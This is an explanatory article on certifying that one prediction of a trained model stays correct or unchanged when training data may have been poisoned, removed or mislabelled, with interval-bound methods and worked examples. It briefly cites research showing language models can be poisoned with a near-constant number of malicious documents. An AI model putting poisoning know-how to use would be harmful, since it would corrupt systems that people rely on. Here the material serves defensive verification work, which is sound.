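# Certifying that a single prediction stays correct or unchanged when the training data changes

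## What has to be proved when the training data might have been different?

In supervised machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The model then predicts labels for new inputs. If a few examples had been missing or labelled differently, training would have produced different parameters, and some predictions would have changed. A point-wise certificate is a proof that, for one input, no change to the training data from a stated set of allowed changes could have made the prediction wrong or, in a weaker version, changed it at all.

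*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) gives the example of a company that sets starting salaries using a model fitted to its current staff's pay. The model proposes $73,000 for one new employee. Changing two salaries in the training data raises the proposal to about $78,000. If discrimination may have lowered each woman's recorded salary by up to $10,000, the proposal could lie anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000. The company can't tell which version of the data is right, but it can ask how much the proposed salary depends on the version used.

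### Training as a function

Let D be a dataset of N pairs (x, y), each an input and its label, and let θ be the list of all the model's parameters. Training is then a function M that takes a dataset and returns parameters:

θ = M(D)

For neural networks, M is usually stochastic gradient descent. It starts from an initial θ and takes a small batch of examples. It computes how the prediction error on that batch changes with each parameter (the gradient), moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next batch. The initial parameters and the order of the examples are normally random, so two runs on the same data give different models. Fixing the initial parameters, the order and settings such as step size makes M a function of the data. A certificate then holds for that one random seed. The model trained on the unmodified D is called the nominal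 model.

The models in question are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers. Layer k multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b:

ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

It then replaces each negative entry with zero, using the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), and passes the result z⁽ᵏ⁾ to the next layer. The first layer receives the input, z⁽⁰⁾ = x. The last layer has no ReLU, and its outputs are the logits, one raw score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. All the weights and biases make up θ.

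### Which changes to the data count

A certificate is meaningful only if it specifies which altered datasets it covers. This set of datasets is the perturbation model, T(D), and the largest number of training points it allows to change is the budget, n. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses three perturbation models.

Under bounded changes, up to n training points may move, each by a limited amount. If I is the set of changed points, then

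‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x′⁽ⁱ⁾‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖y⁽ⁱ⁾ − y′⁽ⁱ⁾‖_q ≤ ν for every i in I, with |I| ≤ n

Here ε limits the change to the features, ν limits the change to the label, and p and q specify the distance measures. With p = ∞, for example, no feature may change by more than ε. Label flipping is the special case ε = 0, q = 0, ν = 1, where the features are fixed and the label may change to any other class.

The usual reason to care about this case is data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to damage the model. A small amount of tampering can do a lot of damage. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, cite an attack that cut a graph network's accuracy by more than 17% with a single flipped label. In their own test on a small social network, one flip reduced another graph network's accuracy by 50%. Training data can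 also be wrong without tampering. Meyer and colleagues give as examples a scale that is off by up to 5 grams and a spam dataset in which 2% of the emails are mislabeled.

Removal allows up to n points to disappear:

D′ = D \ S, with |S| ≤ n

A company faces this situation when its users may demand the deletion of their data, as European law entitles them to do, and it wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without them. The same formula covers an attack that has already happened. If an attacker may have added ten points to the dataset, then the clean dataset is D with some ten points removed, and a prediction that stays the same under every such removal did not depend on the attacker.

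Replacement allows up to n points to give way to arbitrary new ones:

D′ = (D \ S) ∪ S′, with |S| = |S′| ≤ n

Privacy is the usual reason to consider replacing training records. Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy in data analysis, compares the output on two datasets that are identical except that one person's record has been replaced with another's. Replacement also describes an attacker who can insert any data they like. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of malicious documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant as the datasets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). This is a good reason to state the budget as a number of points rather than a percentage.

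Sosnin and colleagues describe replacement as a generalization of both other models. This is strictly true for bounded changes but only loosely true for removal, since a dataset with replaced points still has N of them. An earlier paper from the same group, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), lets the adversary add and/or remove up to n points, so its model does include removal.

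Choosing a perturbation model requires a judgement about the world that mathematics cannot settle. In the salary example, one could assume that women's recorded pay is up to $10,000 too low, or that men's is up to $10,000 too high. Both assumptions describe the same pay gap, but they give different sets T(D), and Meyer and colleagues found that the choice between them can change which predictions are robust.

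### Why not simply retrain?

Certifying the prediction for an input x means proving that, for every D′ in T(D), the model with parameters M(D′) gives x the right label (or the same label as the nominal model). The obvious way to prove this is to train a model on every D′ and check its label for x.

Training a model on every possible altered dataset is sometimes feasible. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues took a two-class dataset of 128 points, allowed one label to flip, and trained all 128 altered models, which gave them a ground truth for checking their certificates. But the number of models grows quickly with the number of flips allowed. There are C(128, k) ways to flip exactly k of the 128 labels, so allowing up to n flips requires summing C(128, k) for k from 1 to n. The last column below assumes that each training run takes one millisecond, which is very fast.

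| Budget n | Altered datasets | Time to train on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 | 8,256 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | about 11 million | 3 hours |
| 10 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7,800 years |

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) used similarly small datasets and could finish an exhaustive search over label flips only for budgets of about four. With larger datasets, exhaustive search becomes infeasible at much smaller budgets. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) count roughly 10²³ possibilities for removing up to 10 points from 1,000, and about 10⁴³² for a budget of 192 on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens. If features may shift by any real amount up to ε, there are infinitely many altered datasets even for n = 1.

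Testing a random sample of possible changes to the training data does not prove that the prediction withstands all of them. If a thousand models retrained this way all agree, a randomly chosen change is unlikely to be harmful, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately.

### From datasets to parameters

The way out is to stop tracking datasets and to track the parameters they lead to. Call a parameter vector reachable if M produces it from some dataset in T(D). Suppose one can compute a set Θ that is sure to contain every reachable vector:

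M(D′) ∈ Θ for every D′ ∈ T(D)

Abstract Gradient Training, an algorithm by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, computes such a set Θ by running gradient descent on ranges of parameters instead of single values. Given Θ, one can check the prediction on the input x under the worst parameters in Θ, without considering the datasets again.

To see that this is legitimate, let J(θ) measure how badly the model with parameters θ does on x. A convenient choice is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, which is negative exactly when the true class wins outright. Then

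max over D′ ∈ T(D) of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ ∈ Θ of J(θ)

To prove this, let D* be an allowed dataset that makes the left side as large as possible. Its parameters M(D*) lie in Θ, so the maximum on the right is at least J(M(D*)), which equals the left side.

If the worst value of J over Θ is negative, no allowed dataset could have led to a misclassification of x, and proving this requires no retraining. The same Θ works for every test input, so the step that takes the most computation, finding Θ, is done only once.

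The inequality runs in only one direction, so a certificate can fail even when the prediction is safe. Suppose the allowed datasets lead to only two parameter vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true class beats its only rival by 1.5 − θ₁ − θ₂. The true class wins by 0.5 under both vectors, so the prediction is safe. The smallest rectangular box around them lets each parameter range independently from 0 to 1, so it also contains (1, 1), where the true class loses by 0.5. The certificate therefore fails, even though no allowed dataset produces that model. More complex shapes can capture the link between θ₁ and θ₂. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, use zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope, to enclose the reachable parameters of linear regression models. Boxes take little computation, which is a great advantage for neural networks with many parameters.

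### Calculating with intervals

A box is a list of intervals, one per parameter, and calculating with it takes only a few rules. Each rule returns an interval that contains every result one could get by picking a number from each input interval:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the products ac, ad, bc and bd
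- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)], because ReLU never decreases

Multiplying two intervals requires all four products of their endpoints, because which products are smallest and largest depends on the endpoints' signs. For example, [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8], where the lower end comes from −1 × 4.

Suppose a neuron receives the input 2, its weight lies in [0.5, 1], and its bias lies in [−1.2, −0.8]. Multiplying the input by the weight gives [1, 2], adding the bias gives [−0.2, 1.2], and applying the ReLU gives [0, 1.2]. The neuron's output lies in that last interval for every weight and bias in the given ranges. A whole network, and a whole training run, is a long sequence of such steps. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) states the condition for each step: the set version G of an ordinary operation g must satisfy g(u) ∈ G(U) for every u in the set U. If every step meets this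 condition, the final interval contains every possible final value.

The computed interval may include impossible values, because the rules treat each occurrence of a variable as independent. If a lies in [1, 2], then a − a is zero, but the subtraction rule returns [−1, 1].

Drews and colleagues give a small example in which intervals replace retraining. Their dataset has 13 points, each with a number and a label of black or white, and the task is to classify the number 5. A decision tree with a single split divides the points at 10. Seven of the nine points on the lower side are white, so the tree classifies 5 as white with probability 7/9, about 0.78. If up to two points may be removed, checking the prediction directly means training 92 trees. But a split at 10 remains a best choice whichever points are removed. The lower side then has at worst five white points out of seven and at best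 seven out of seven, so the probability of white lies in [0.71, 1] and white keeps its majority in every case.

### How this differs from robustness at test time

Most work on certified robustness is about changes to the input of a fixed, trained network rather than changes to its training data. For example, the goal may be to prove that an image keeps its label when an adversary can alter each pixel by a tiny amount. The weights are known constants, and the proof concerns one pass through the network.

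Lorenz and colleagues point out that even test-time verification, where the weights are fixed and only the input varies, is NP-complete, and they explain why training is harder. A change to the training data acts through every forward pass and gradient computation, and an early shift in the parameters feeds into all later steps. The weights also become uncertain, so in a layer after the first, the product W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ multiplies two uncertain quantities, whereas in test-time analysis one of them is constant. Altered training data can also affect every prediction the model makes, while an altered input affects only one.

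The test-time literature's tools, such as interval arithmetic, and its terms for describing the quality of a proof method still apply.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Soundness alone isn't enough, since a method that never certifies anything is sound. But a method must be sound, because otherwise its certificates don't prove that a prediction stays correct or unchanged.

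The enclosure argument is sound but not complete. If the check over Θ succeeds, the prediction is safe. If it fails, there are three possible explanations, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which applies: some allowed dataset causes an error; Θ contains a vector that would cause an error but that no allowed dataset produces, as the box did with (1, 1); or the bounds on the logits over Θ are too loose.

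Sabanayagam and colleagues call complete certificates exact, and want them because the looseness of incomplete methods varies between architectures. If an incomplete method certifies more predictions for network A than for network B, A may be more robust or just easier to bound. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) define the true certified radius of a test input as the largest number of label flips that cannot change its prediction. An exact method returns this radius, while an incomplete one returns a lower bound. If the true radius is 40 and the method proves 3, the proof is correct but not very useful. Mohgaonkar and colleagues make roughly this complaint about bounds on the parameters of neural networks, which they say can become vacuous within a few training iterations, especially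 when there are more than two classes.

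## What do "certified correct" and "certified stable" say about one prediction?

Let θ = M(D) be the nominal parameters, and let Θ be a parameter set that contains every reachable parameter vector. Write f(x, θ) for the label that the model with parameters θ gives the input x, and y for the true label. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues define two certificates for the prediction on x:

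- certified correct: f(x, θ′) = y for every θ′ in Θ
- certified stable: f(x, θ′) = f(x, θ) for every θ′ in Θ

A prediction is certified correct if every model in Θ gives x its true label. It is certified stable if every model in Θ gives x the same label as the nominal model.

Drews and colleagues define robustness directly over datasets: f(x, M(D′)) = f(x, M(D)) for every D′ in T(D). Certified stability implies this property, but a prediction can have this property without being certified stable.

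### How the two certificates are related

A prediction is certified correct exactly when it is certified stable and the nominal model gets x right. This holds because all three perturbation models allow "up to n changes", which includes leaving the dataset unaltered, so θ lies in Θ. If every vector in Θ gives x the label y, then θ does too, so every vector agrees with θ. Conversely, if every vector agrees with θ and θ gives x the label y, then every vector gives x the label y.

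The equivalence can fail if the perturbation model leaves out D. Someone who is sure that exactly ten training points are fake might allow only the datasets with ten points removed. The models trained on those datasets could all label x correctly while the model trained on D labels it incorrectly. When Drews and colleagues describe ten suspect points, they include D among the allowed datasets.

With D included, there are four cases:

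| Nominal prediction | Stability check over Θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Succeeds | Certified correct and stable: no allowed change makes it wrong |
| Wrong | Succeeds | Certified stable only: no allowed change makes it right |
| Right | Fails | No certificate: an allowed change might make it wrong |
| Wrong | Fails | No certificate: an allowed change might make it right |

A prediction can easily be stable but wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learner that ignores its data and labels every input negative. Its predictions stay the same however much the training data changes, but they are wrong on every positive input.

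Stability is still useful when the main worry is that someone tampered with the training data. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, gives the example of a loan or parole decision, where one wants to know that nobody forced the outcome this way. Rosenfeld writes of a stable prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". An applicant who gets a stable but wrong refusal can rule out the allowed data changes as the cause.

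### Stability needs no label

The stability check uses only x, θ and Θ, so an operator can run it on a live query, whose true label is not yet known, and return the certificate with the answer. The correctness check also needs the true label y, so it can be run only on labelled test data. If 80% of test predictions are certified correct, that is evidence about future queries from the same source, but it doesn't prove that the prediction for any particular query is correct.

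Balcan and colleagues show that one can certify correctness without a label by assuming more. They assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of functions and that an adversary has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. The true rule makes no errors on the clean data, so it mislabels at most a fraction η of the corrupted data. It is therefore among the functions in the class whose error rate on the corrupted data is at most η. If all of these functions give x the same label, that label is correct.

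The first assumption is strong. The designer of a spam filter rarely knows that some function in the chosen class would classify every email correctly. Balcan and colleagues also cover the case where no such function exists. The guarantee is then weaker, because the learner can be wrong about x, but only if every low-error function in the class is wrong about it too.

### When the check fails

When a check fails, a harmful dataset may exist, or the method may be too loose to rule one out. This ambiguity remains even when the range computed for each parameter is as tight as possible. For their dataset of 128 points with one label flip, Sosnin and colleagues computed the exact range of each of the model's ten parameters, so that some real flip reaches each end of each range. There was still a small gap between the inputs they could certify and the inputs that were safe, because the box formed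 by these ranges also contains combinations of parameters that no flip produces.

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to search for a harmful dataset, though failing to find one proves nothing. If an attack succeeds with 30 label flips and a certificate covers 20, the number of flips the prediction can withstand is between 20 and 29. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) attacked their own certified classifier to get such an upper limit, and found that it tracked the certified lower limit reasonably well.

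The ambiguity disappears for some simple models. Meyer and colleagues solve the problem exactly for linear regression with label errors. When their check fails, it produces a specific set of altered labels that moves the prediction too far.

### The largest certified budget

A dataset with at most three changes is also a dataset with at most five changes. In general, if m ≤ n, the datasets allowed at budget m are a subset of those allowed at budget n, so a set Θ that is valid for n is also valid for m. A certificate at budget n therefore covers every smaller budget, and each input x has a largest certified budget:

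n*(x) = the largest n at which the prediction on x is certified stable

At n = 0 the only allowed dataset is D, so Θ can be the single point θ, every prediction is stable, and n* is at least 0. For larger budgets, one can compute a separate Θ for each n in a list, such as 1 to 15, and find the largest n at which the check succeeds. If loose bounds made the check fail at 5 but succeed at 6, the prediction would still be safe at 5.

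The value of n* depends on the perturbation model. A certificate against replacing n points also holds against flipping n labels, since a flipped label is one kind of replacement, but a certificate against label flips may not cover other replacements.

Definitions of the radius differ by one between papers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines the stability radius as the smallest budget that changes the output, so a radius of 8 means the output is safe up to 7 changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues report, for each prediction, the number of flips guaranteed not to change it, which matches n*.

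### Certified accuracy and the certified-stable rate

These certificates describe one prediction at a time. To describe a model, one counts them over a test set. For a test set of a given size and a budget n:

- certified-stable rate = the fraction of inputs with n* ≥ n
- certified accuracy = the fraction of inputs with n* ≥ n whose nominal prediction is also right

Sabanayagam and colleagues call the certified-stable rate the certified ratio.

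In an example with five test inputs, the model gets three right, with n* equal to 8, 3 and 0, and two wrong, with n* equal to 5 and 0.

| Budget n | Certified-stable rate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |

When the budget n is 0, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As n grows, certified accuracy and the certified-stable rate can only fall or stay level. The gap between them is the fraction of predictions that are certified stable but wrong, so a high certified-stable rate alone can be misleading.

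Certified accuracy also needs a baseline, such as a classifier that always gives the same label. Its certified accuracy is 50% on a balanced two-class dataset and about 10% with ten equally common classes, however large the budget. Rosenfeld and colleagues include this constant classifier in their plots.

### Models with one output, regression and text

Many two-class models have a single output s(x, θ) and predict +1 or −1 according to its sign. The prediction is certified stable if s(x, θ′) has the same sign for every θ′ in Θ, and certified correct if y · s(x, θ′) > 0 for every θ′ in Θ. Sabanayagam and colleagues count an output of exactly zero as a misclassification, which is the cautious choice.

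In regression the output is a number, and almost any change to the data moves it a little. The definitions therefore need a tolerance τ:

- stable within τ: |f(x, θ′) − f(x, θ)| ≤ τ for every θ′ in Θ
- correct within τ: |f(x, θ′) − y| ≤ τ for every θ′ in Θ

Meyer and colleagues define stability across possible training datasets. In their example, the proposed salary of $73,000 could have been between $68,000 and $83,000 if the training data had been different, so it is stable within $10,000 but not within $5,000.

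The simple relation between the two certificates no longer holds when a tolerance is allowed. Suppose the right salary for this employee is $75,000. Every possible proposal is within $8,000 of it, so the prediction is correct within $8,000, but it is stable only within $10,000. In general, a prediction that is correct within τ is guaranteed to be stable only within 2τ. Likewise, a prediction that is stable within τ, and whose nominal value is within τ of the truth, is guaranteed to be correct only within 2τ.

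For generated text, stability can be stricter than necessary. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 50,000, and many different continuations are equally good. Ghitu and Wicker define a text as stable if no token changes. They also define a separate property, validity, which holds if no allowed dataset makes the model produce an output from a predefined harmful set. For example, advice to clean a surface with bleach and water could start with a different word and still be safe, but advice to mix bleach with ammonia would be harmful.

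### Point-wise and collective certificates

All the certificates so far are point-wise, meaning each is based on the worst training set for one input. Different inputs may have different worst training sets, but the model is trained on only one. Counting point-wise certificates can therefore underestimate how many predictions stay correct or unchanged.

Consider a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let input a be closest to training point p, and input b closest to another point q. The budget is one label flip. Flipping the label of p changes the prediction for a, and flipping the label of q changes the prediction for b, so a point-wise count certifies neither. But no single flip changes both, so at least one of the two predictions always survives. A collective certificate captures this. It gives a lower bound on

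min over D′ ∈ T(D) of the number of test inputs whose prediction stays the same

The difference can be large in practice. Sabanayagam and colleagues classified the nodes of Cora-MLb, a two-class graph, using 20 labelled nodes for training. With a budget of four label flips (20%), their point-wise method certified no prediction by any graph network. Their collective method guaranteed that more than 40% of the test predictions would survive for each network they plotted. Both methods are exact, so loose bounds cannot explain the difference.

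Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, argue that the collective measure suits data poisoning better because a poisoned training set affects every prediction at once. They study bagging, in which many models trained on samples of the data vote on each label. Finding the largest number of predictions that one attack can change is NP-hard, so they split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the worst cases. This gives a valid but looser bound, and the time needed grows linearly with the number of test inputs. If each group contains one input, the method simply counts point-wise certificates.

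A collective certificate does not identify which predictions survive. In the nearest-neighbour example, the person whose case is input a learns nothing about their own result. Rosenfeld and colleagues prefer point-wise certificates for decisions about individuals because a guarantee for a fraction of the population leaves the rest unprotected and does not identify them.

A collective certificate computed from Θ also needs a Θ that preserves the links between parameters. Suppose one flip moves only θ₁ and changes the prediction for a, while another moves only θ₂ and changes the prediction for b. The smallest box around the reachable vectors also contains a vector with both parameters moved. Both predictions change under that vector, so the collective check over the box guarantees nothing, just like the point-wise count. Sosnin and colleagues note that their parameter bounds can be used for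 collective certificates with more computation, but they focus on point-wise ones.

### Where the definitions come from

Earlier certified defences against poisoning mostly bounded a model's error over the whole test distribution. An attacker could still target one input without violating such a bound. In early 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced the term "pointwise" certified defence for a classifier that attaches a guarantee to each prediction, and described theirs as the first for any type of data poisoning. Drews and colleagues had proved the stability of single predictions a few months earlier, though they aimed to verify a standard way of training decision trees rather than to build a more robust classifier.

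The same definition also comes from database research. A table with a missing entry, such as one person's age, stands for many complete tables, one for each value the entry could have. Database theorists call these tables possible worlds, and a certain answer to a query is one that the query returns in every possible world. In *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the query with training a classifier and applying it to an input. They call a prediction certain if the classifiers trained on all possible worlds agree on it.

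This is stability under a different perturbation model. No budget limits how many incomplete rows may change at once, but each can take only one of its listed candidate values. With N rows and up to M candidates each, there can be as many as Mᴺ worlds. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with two classes, Karlaš and colleagues showed how to check certainty in time proportional to N × M. They can also count the worlds that support each label, which gives more information about an uncertain prediction than a failed check does.

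They assume that the true value of each entry is among its candidates, so the true dataset is one of the possible worlds. If a prediction is certain, a model trained on the true data would make the same prediction, and correcting the data cannot change it. Karlaš and colleagues use this to reduce the work of data cleaning. A person corrects the rows that contribute most to the uncertainty and can stop once every prediction on a validation set is certain.

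## How do bounds on the logits turn into a certificate?

Both certificates for an input x depend on every parameter vector in Θ, which usually contains infinitely many, so checking each vector is impossible. Because the predicted class is the one with the highest logit, it is enough to know how low its logit can fall and how high the others can rise.

Let sₖ(θ′) be the logit of class k when the model with parameters θ′ receives x. Suppose the numbers Lₖ and Uₖ bound this logit over the whole of Θ:

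Lₖ ≤ sₖ(θ′) ≤ Uₖ for every θ′ in Θ

Interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer, is one way to compute such bounds. Let t be the class that the nominal model predicts. Sosnin and colleagues use this rule:

- If Lₜ ≥ Uₖ for every other class k, the prediction is certified stable.
- If t is also the true label, the prediction is certified correct.

To prove the rule, take any θ′ in Θ and any class k other than t. Then

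sₜ(θ′) ≥ Lₜ ≥ Uₖ ≥ sₖ(θ′)

so no class has a higher logit than t, and the model with parameters θ′ predicts t unless there is a tie. Since θ′ could be any vector in Θ, every model in Θ predicts t. If t is the true label, every model in Θ is right about x.

When the test fails, the same bounds may still rule out some labels. If Uᵢ < Lⱼ, the logit for class i is always below the logit for class j, so no model in Θ predicts i. In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues use this to check whether all the remaining labels are in a safe set. They suggest that for a driving system, mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe, but mistaking a person for a lane marking is not. Suppose the input shows a person, and the logits lie in [2, 4] for "person", [1, 3] for "cyclist" and [−1, 0.5] for "lane marking". The prediction "person" is not certified stable, because its lower bound of 2 is below the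 upper bound of 3 for "cyclist". But the upper bound for "lane marking" is below the lower bounds for both other classes, so no allowed change to the training data could have made the system take this person for a lane marking.

### Ties

If Lₜ equals Uₖ, the bounds guarantee only that class t's logit is at least as large as class k's. The two logits could be equal, and the label would then depend on how the program breaks ties.

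Suppose the program breaks ties by picking the lowest-numbered class, the nominal model predicts class 2, and L₂ = U₁ = 1.5. If some θ′ in Θ makes both logits 1.5, that model predicts class 1. The rule with ≥ would still certify class 2, so it would be unsound. It would be sound if the program always broke ties in favour of t. Under the lowest-number convention, equality is safe for classes numbered above t, but classes numbered below t need Lₜ > Uₖ. The strict test, Lₜ > Uₖ for every other class, works under any convention because it rules out ties with t.

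The literature is inconsistent about whether ties are allowed. Sosnin and colleagues write that the lower bound on one logit must exceed the upper bounds on the others, but they use ≥ in their formula. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, require one logit to be larger than all the others, but their pseudocode accepts a difference of zero.

ReLU networks can easily produce exact ties between logits. If every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero and the last layer has no biases, every logit is zero.

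Rounding can also make a computed lower bound slightly too high, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Lorenz and colleagues note that the guarantees in *FullCert* hold for exact arithmetic, and they expect the effect of rounding to be negligible in practice. That is reasonable when the gap between the bounds is 0.5, but not when it is 10⁻⁷. Requiring the gap to exceed a small tolerance helps, but a full proof needs software that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

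### Models with a single output

For a two-class model that predicts the sign of one output s, suppose that s lies in [L, U] for every θ′ in Θ. The test is:

- L > 0: every model in Θ predicts +1
- U < 0: every model in Θ predicts −1
- L ≤ 0 ≤ U: no certificate

In the first two cases the prediction is certified stable, and it is also certified correct if the predicted label matches y. Many such models convert s into a probability with the sigmoid. This probability is above one half exactly when s is positive, so the test doesn't require bounds on the probability.

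In regression, one compares the interval [L, U] with a tolerance τ. Let ŷ be the nominal prediction and y the true value:

- stable within τ if ŷ − τ ≤ L and U ≤ ŷ + τ
- correct within τ if y − τ ≤ L and U ≤ y + τ

These tests work because the point of an interval farthest from a given number is always an endpoint. The tests can include equality because the definitions allow an error of exactly τ.

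The same fact bounds a regression model's squared error. The largest value it can take is the larger of (L − y)² and (U − y)². The smallest is zero if y lies in [L, U], and otherwise the smaller of those two squares. If the true value y is 10 and the output lies in [9, 12], the squared error is between 0 and 4. Averaging the upper bounds over a test set gives an upper bound on the mean squared error of every model in Θ. Sosnin and colleagues report this bound for their regression models.

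### Why separate bounds can fail on a safe prediction

The test on separate logit bounds is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a model has one uncertain parameter θ, which lies in [0, 2], and its two logits are

s₁ = θ + 1 and s₂ = θ

The logit s₁ always exceeds s₂ by exactly 1, so the prediction is always class 1. But s₁ lies in [1, 3] and s₂ lies in [0, 2], so L₁ = 1 is less than U₂ = 2 and the test fails. The test compares s₁ at θ = 0 with s₂ at θ = 2, although no single model produces both values.

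The remedy is to bound the difference between the logits. For each rival class k, define the margin

mₖ(θ′) = sₜ(θ′) − sₖ(θ′)

and compute a lower bound on it over Θ. If this lower bound is positive for every rival, the prediction is certified stable. The proof is immediate, since a positive margin means that t beats k. In the example the margin is (θ + 1) − θ = 1, and the test succeeds.

Checking the rival classes one at a time does not weaken the certificate. The prediction is stable only if every margin is positive at every parameter vector, so it does not matter if the margins against two rivals are smallest at different vectors.

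The separate test is a crude version of the margin test. The logit bounds imply mₖ(θ′) ≥ Lₜ − Uₖ, and the strict form of the separate test checks whether this lower bound is positive. Bounding the margin directly can give a higher lower bound.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe such a calculation for networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the hidden values z, so the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum:

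sₜ − sₖ = (wₜ − wₖ) · z + (bₜ − bₖ)

Here wₜ and wₖ are the two classes' weights in the last layer, and bₜ and bₖ are their biases. If we subtract the weights before multiplying by z, each hidden value appears only once. With separate bounds, each hidden value appears twice, and interval arithmetic allows it to be low in one logit and high in the other. The same rearrangement works when the weights are intervals, and it adds little computation because it changes only the last layer.

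### A worked example

Take a network with input x = 1, one hidden neuron and two logits. The hidden neuron multiplies the input by a weight v, giving h = v. The logits are w₁h and w₂h, and there are no biases. The nominal weights are v = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so the nominal logits are 2 and 1 and the model predicts class 1. Now suppose that changes to the training data could move each weight by up to r, so that

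- h lies in [1 − r, 1 + r]
- w₁ lies in [2 − r, 2 + r]
- w₂ lies in [1 − r, 1 + r]

For r below 1 all these values are positive, so each logit is lowest when both its factors are lowest and highest when both are highest. At r = 0.1 the first logit lies in [1.9 × 0.9, 2.1 × 1.1] = [1.71, 2.31] and the second in [0.9 × 0.9, 1.1 × 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21]. Since 1.71 is greater than 1.21, the separate test succeeds.

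At r = 0.3 the intervals are [1.19, 2.99] and [0.49, 1.69], and the separate test fails because 1.19 is less than 1.69. But the first logit equals 1.19 only if h = 0.7, and the second equals 1.69 only if h = 1.3. When h is 0.7, the second logit is at most 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so class 1 still has the larger logit.

The margin test takes this into account. The margin is

w₁h − w₂h = (w₁ − w₂)h

The difference w₁ − w₂ lies in [1 − 2r, 1 + 2r]. When r = 0.3, this difference is at least 0.4 and h is at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Because the margin is positive, the prediction is certified stable.

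The cut-off for each test follows from a short calculation. The separate test requires the first logit's lower bound to exceed the second logit's upper bound:

(2 − r)(1 − r) − (1 + r)² = (2 − 3r + r²) − (1 + 2r + r²) = 1 − 5r

This is positive exactly when r < 0.2. For r up to 0.5, the lower bound on the margin is (1 − 2r)(1 − r), which is positive exactly when r < 0.5.

| r | Lower bound of logit 1 | Upper bound of logit 2 | Difference | Lower bound on the margin |
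|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.69 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.96 | −1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.50 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.5 is exact for the box. At r = 0.5, the weights w₁ and w₂ can both be 1.5, which produces a tie. For any larger r, the box contains a model with w₁ = 2 − r and w₂ = 1 + r. Its w₂ is larger, so with h = 1 it predicts class 2, and no test could certify the prediction for this box. However, perhaps no allowed dataset produces that model.

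### When the margin test helps

The margin test improves on the separate test only if the two logits share an uncertain quantity. It helps when there are hidden layers, since all the logits depend on the same hidden values. In a linear classifier, each class has its own weights and the input is fixed. If Θ is a box, the predicted class's weights can be at their worst while a rival's weights are at their best, so the separate test is already exact.

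It cannot repair looseness from earlier layers. Lorenz and colleagues work through a small network with fixed weights and two uncertain inputs, a and b, each in [0, 2]. Its single output is

ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b)

Interval arithmetic puts the first term in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 4], so the output lies in [−4, 2] and its sign is uncertain. The true range is [−4, 0]. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on a and b. This happens even though the output is a single number, with no separate logits to combine. The output is zero whenever b = 0, so even the exact range certifies the label −1 only if the model counts zero as −1.

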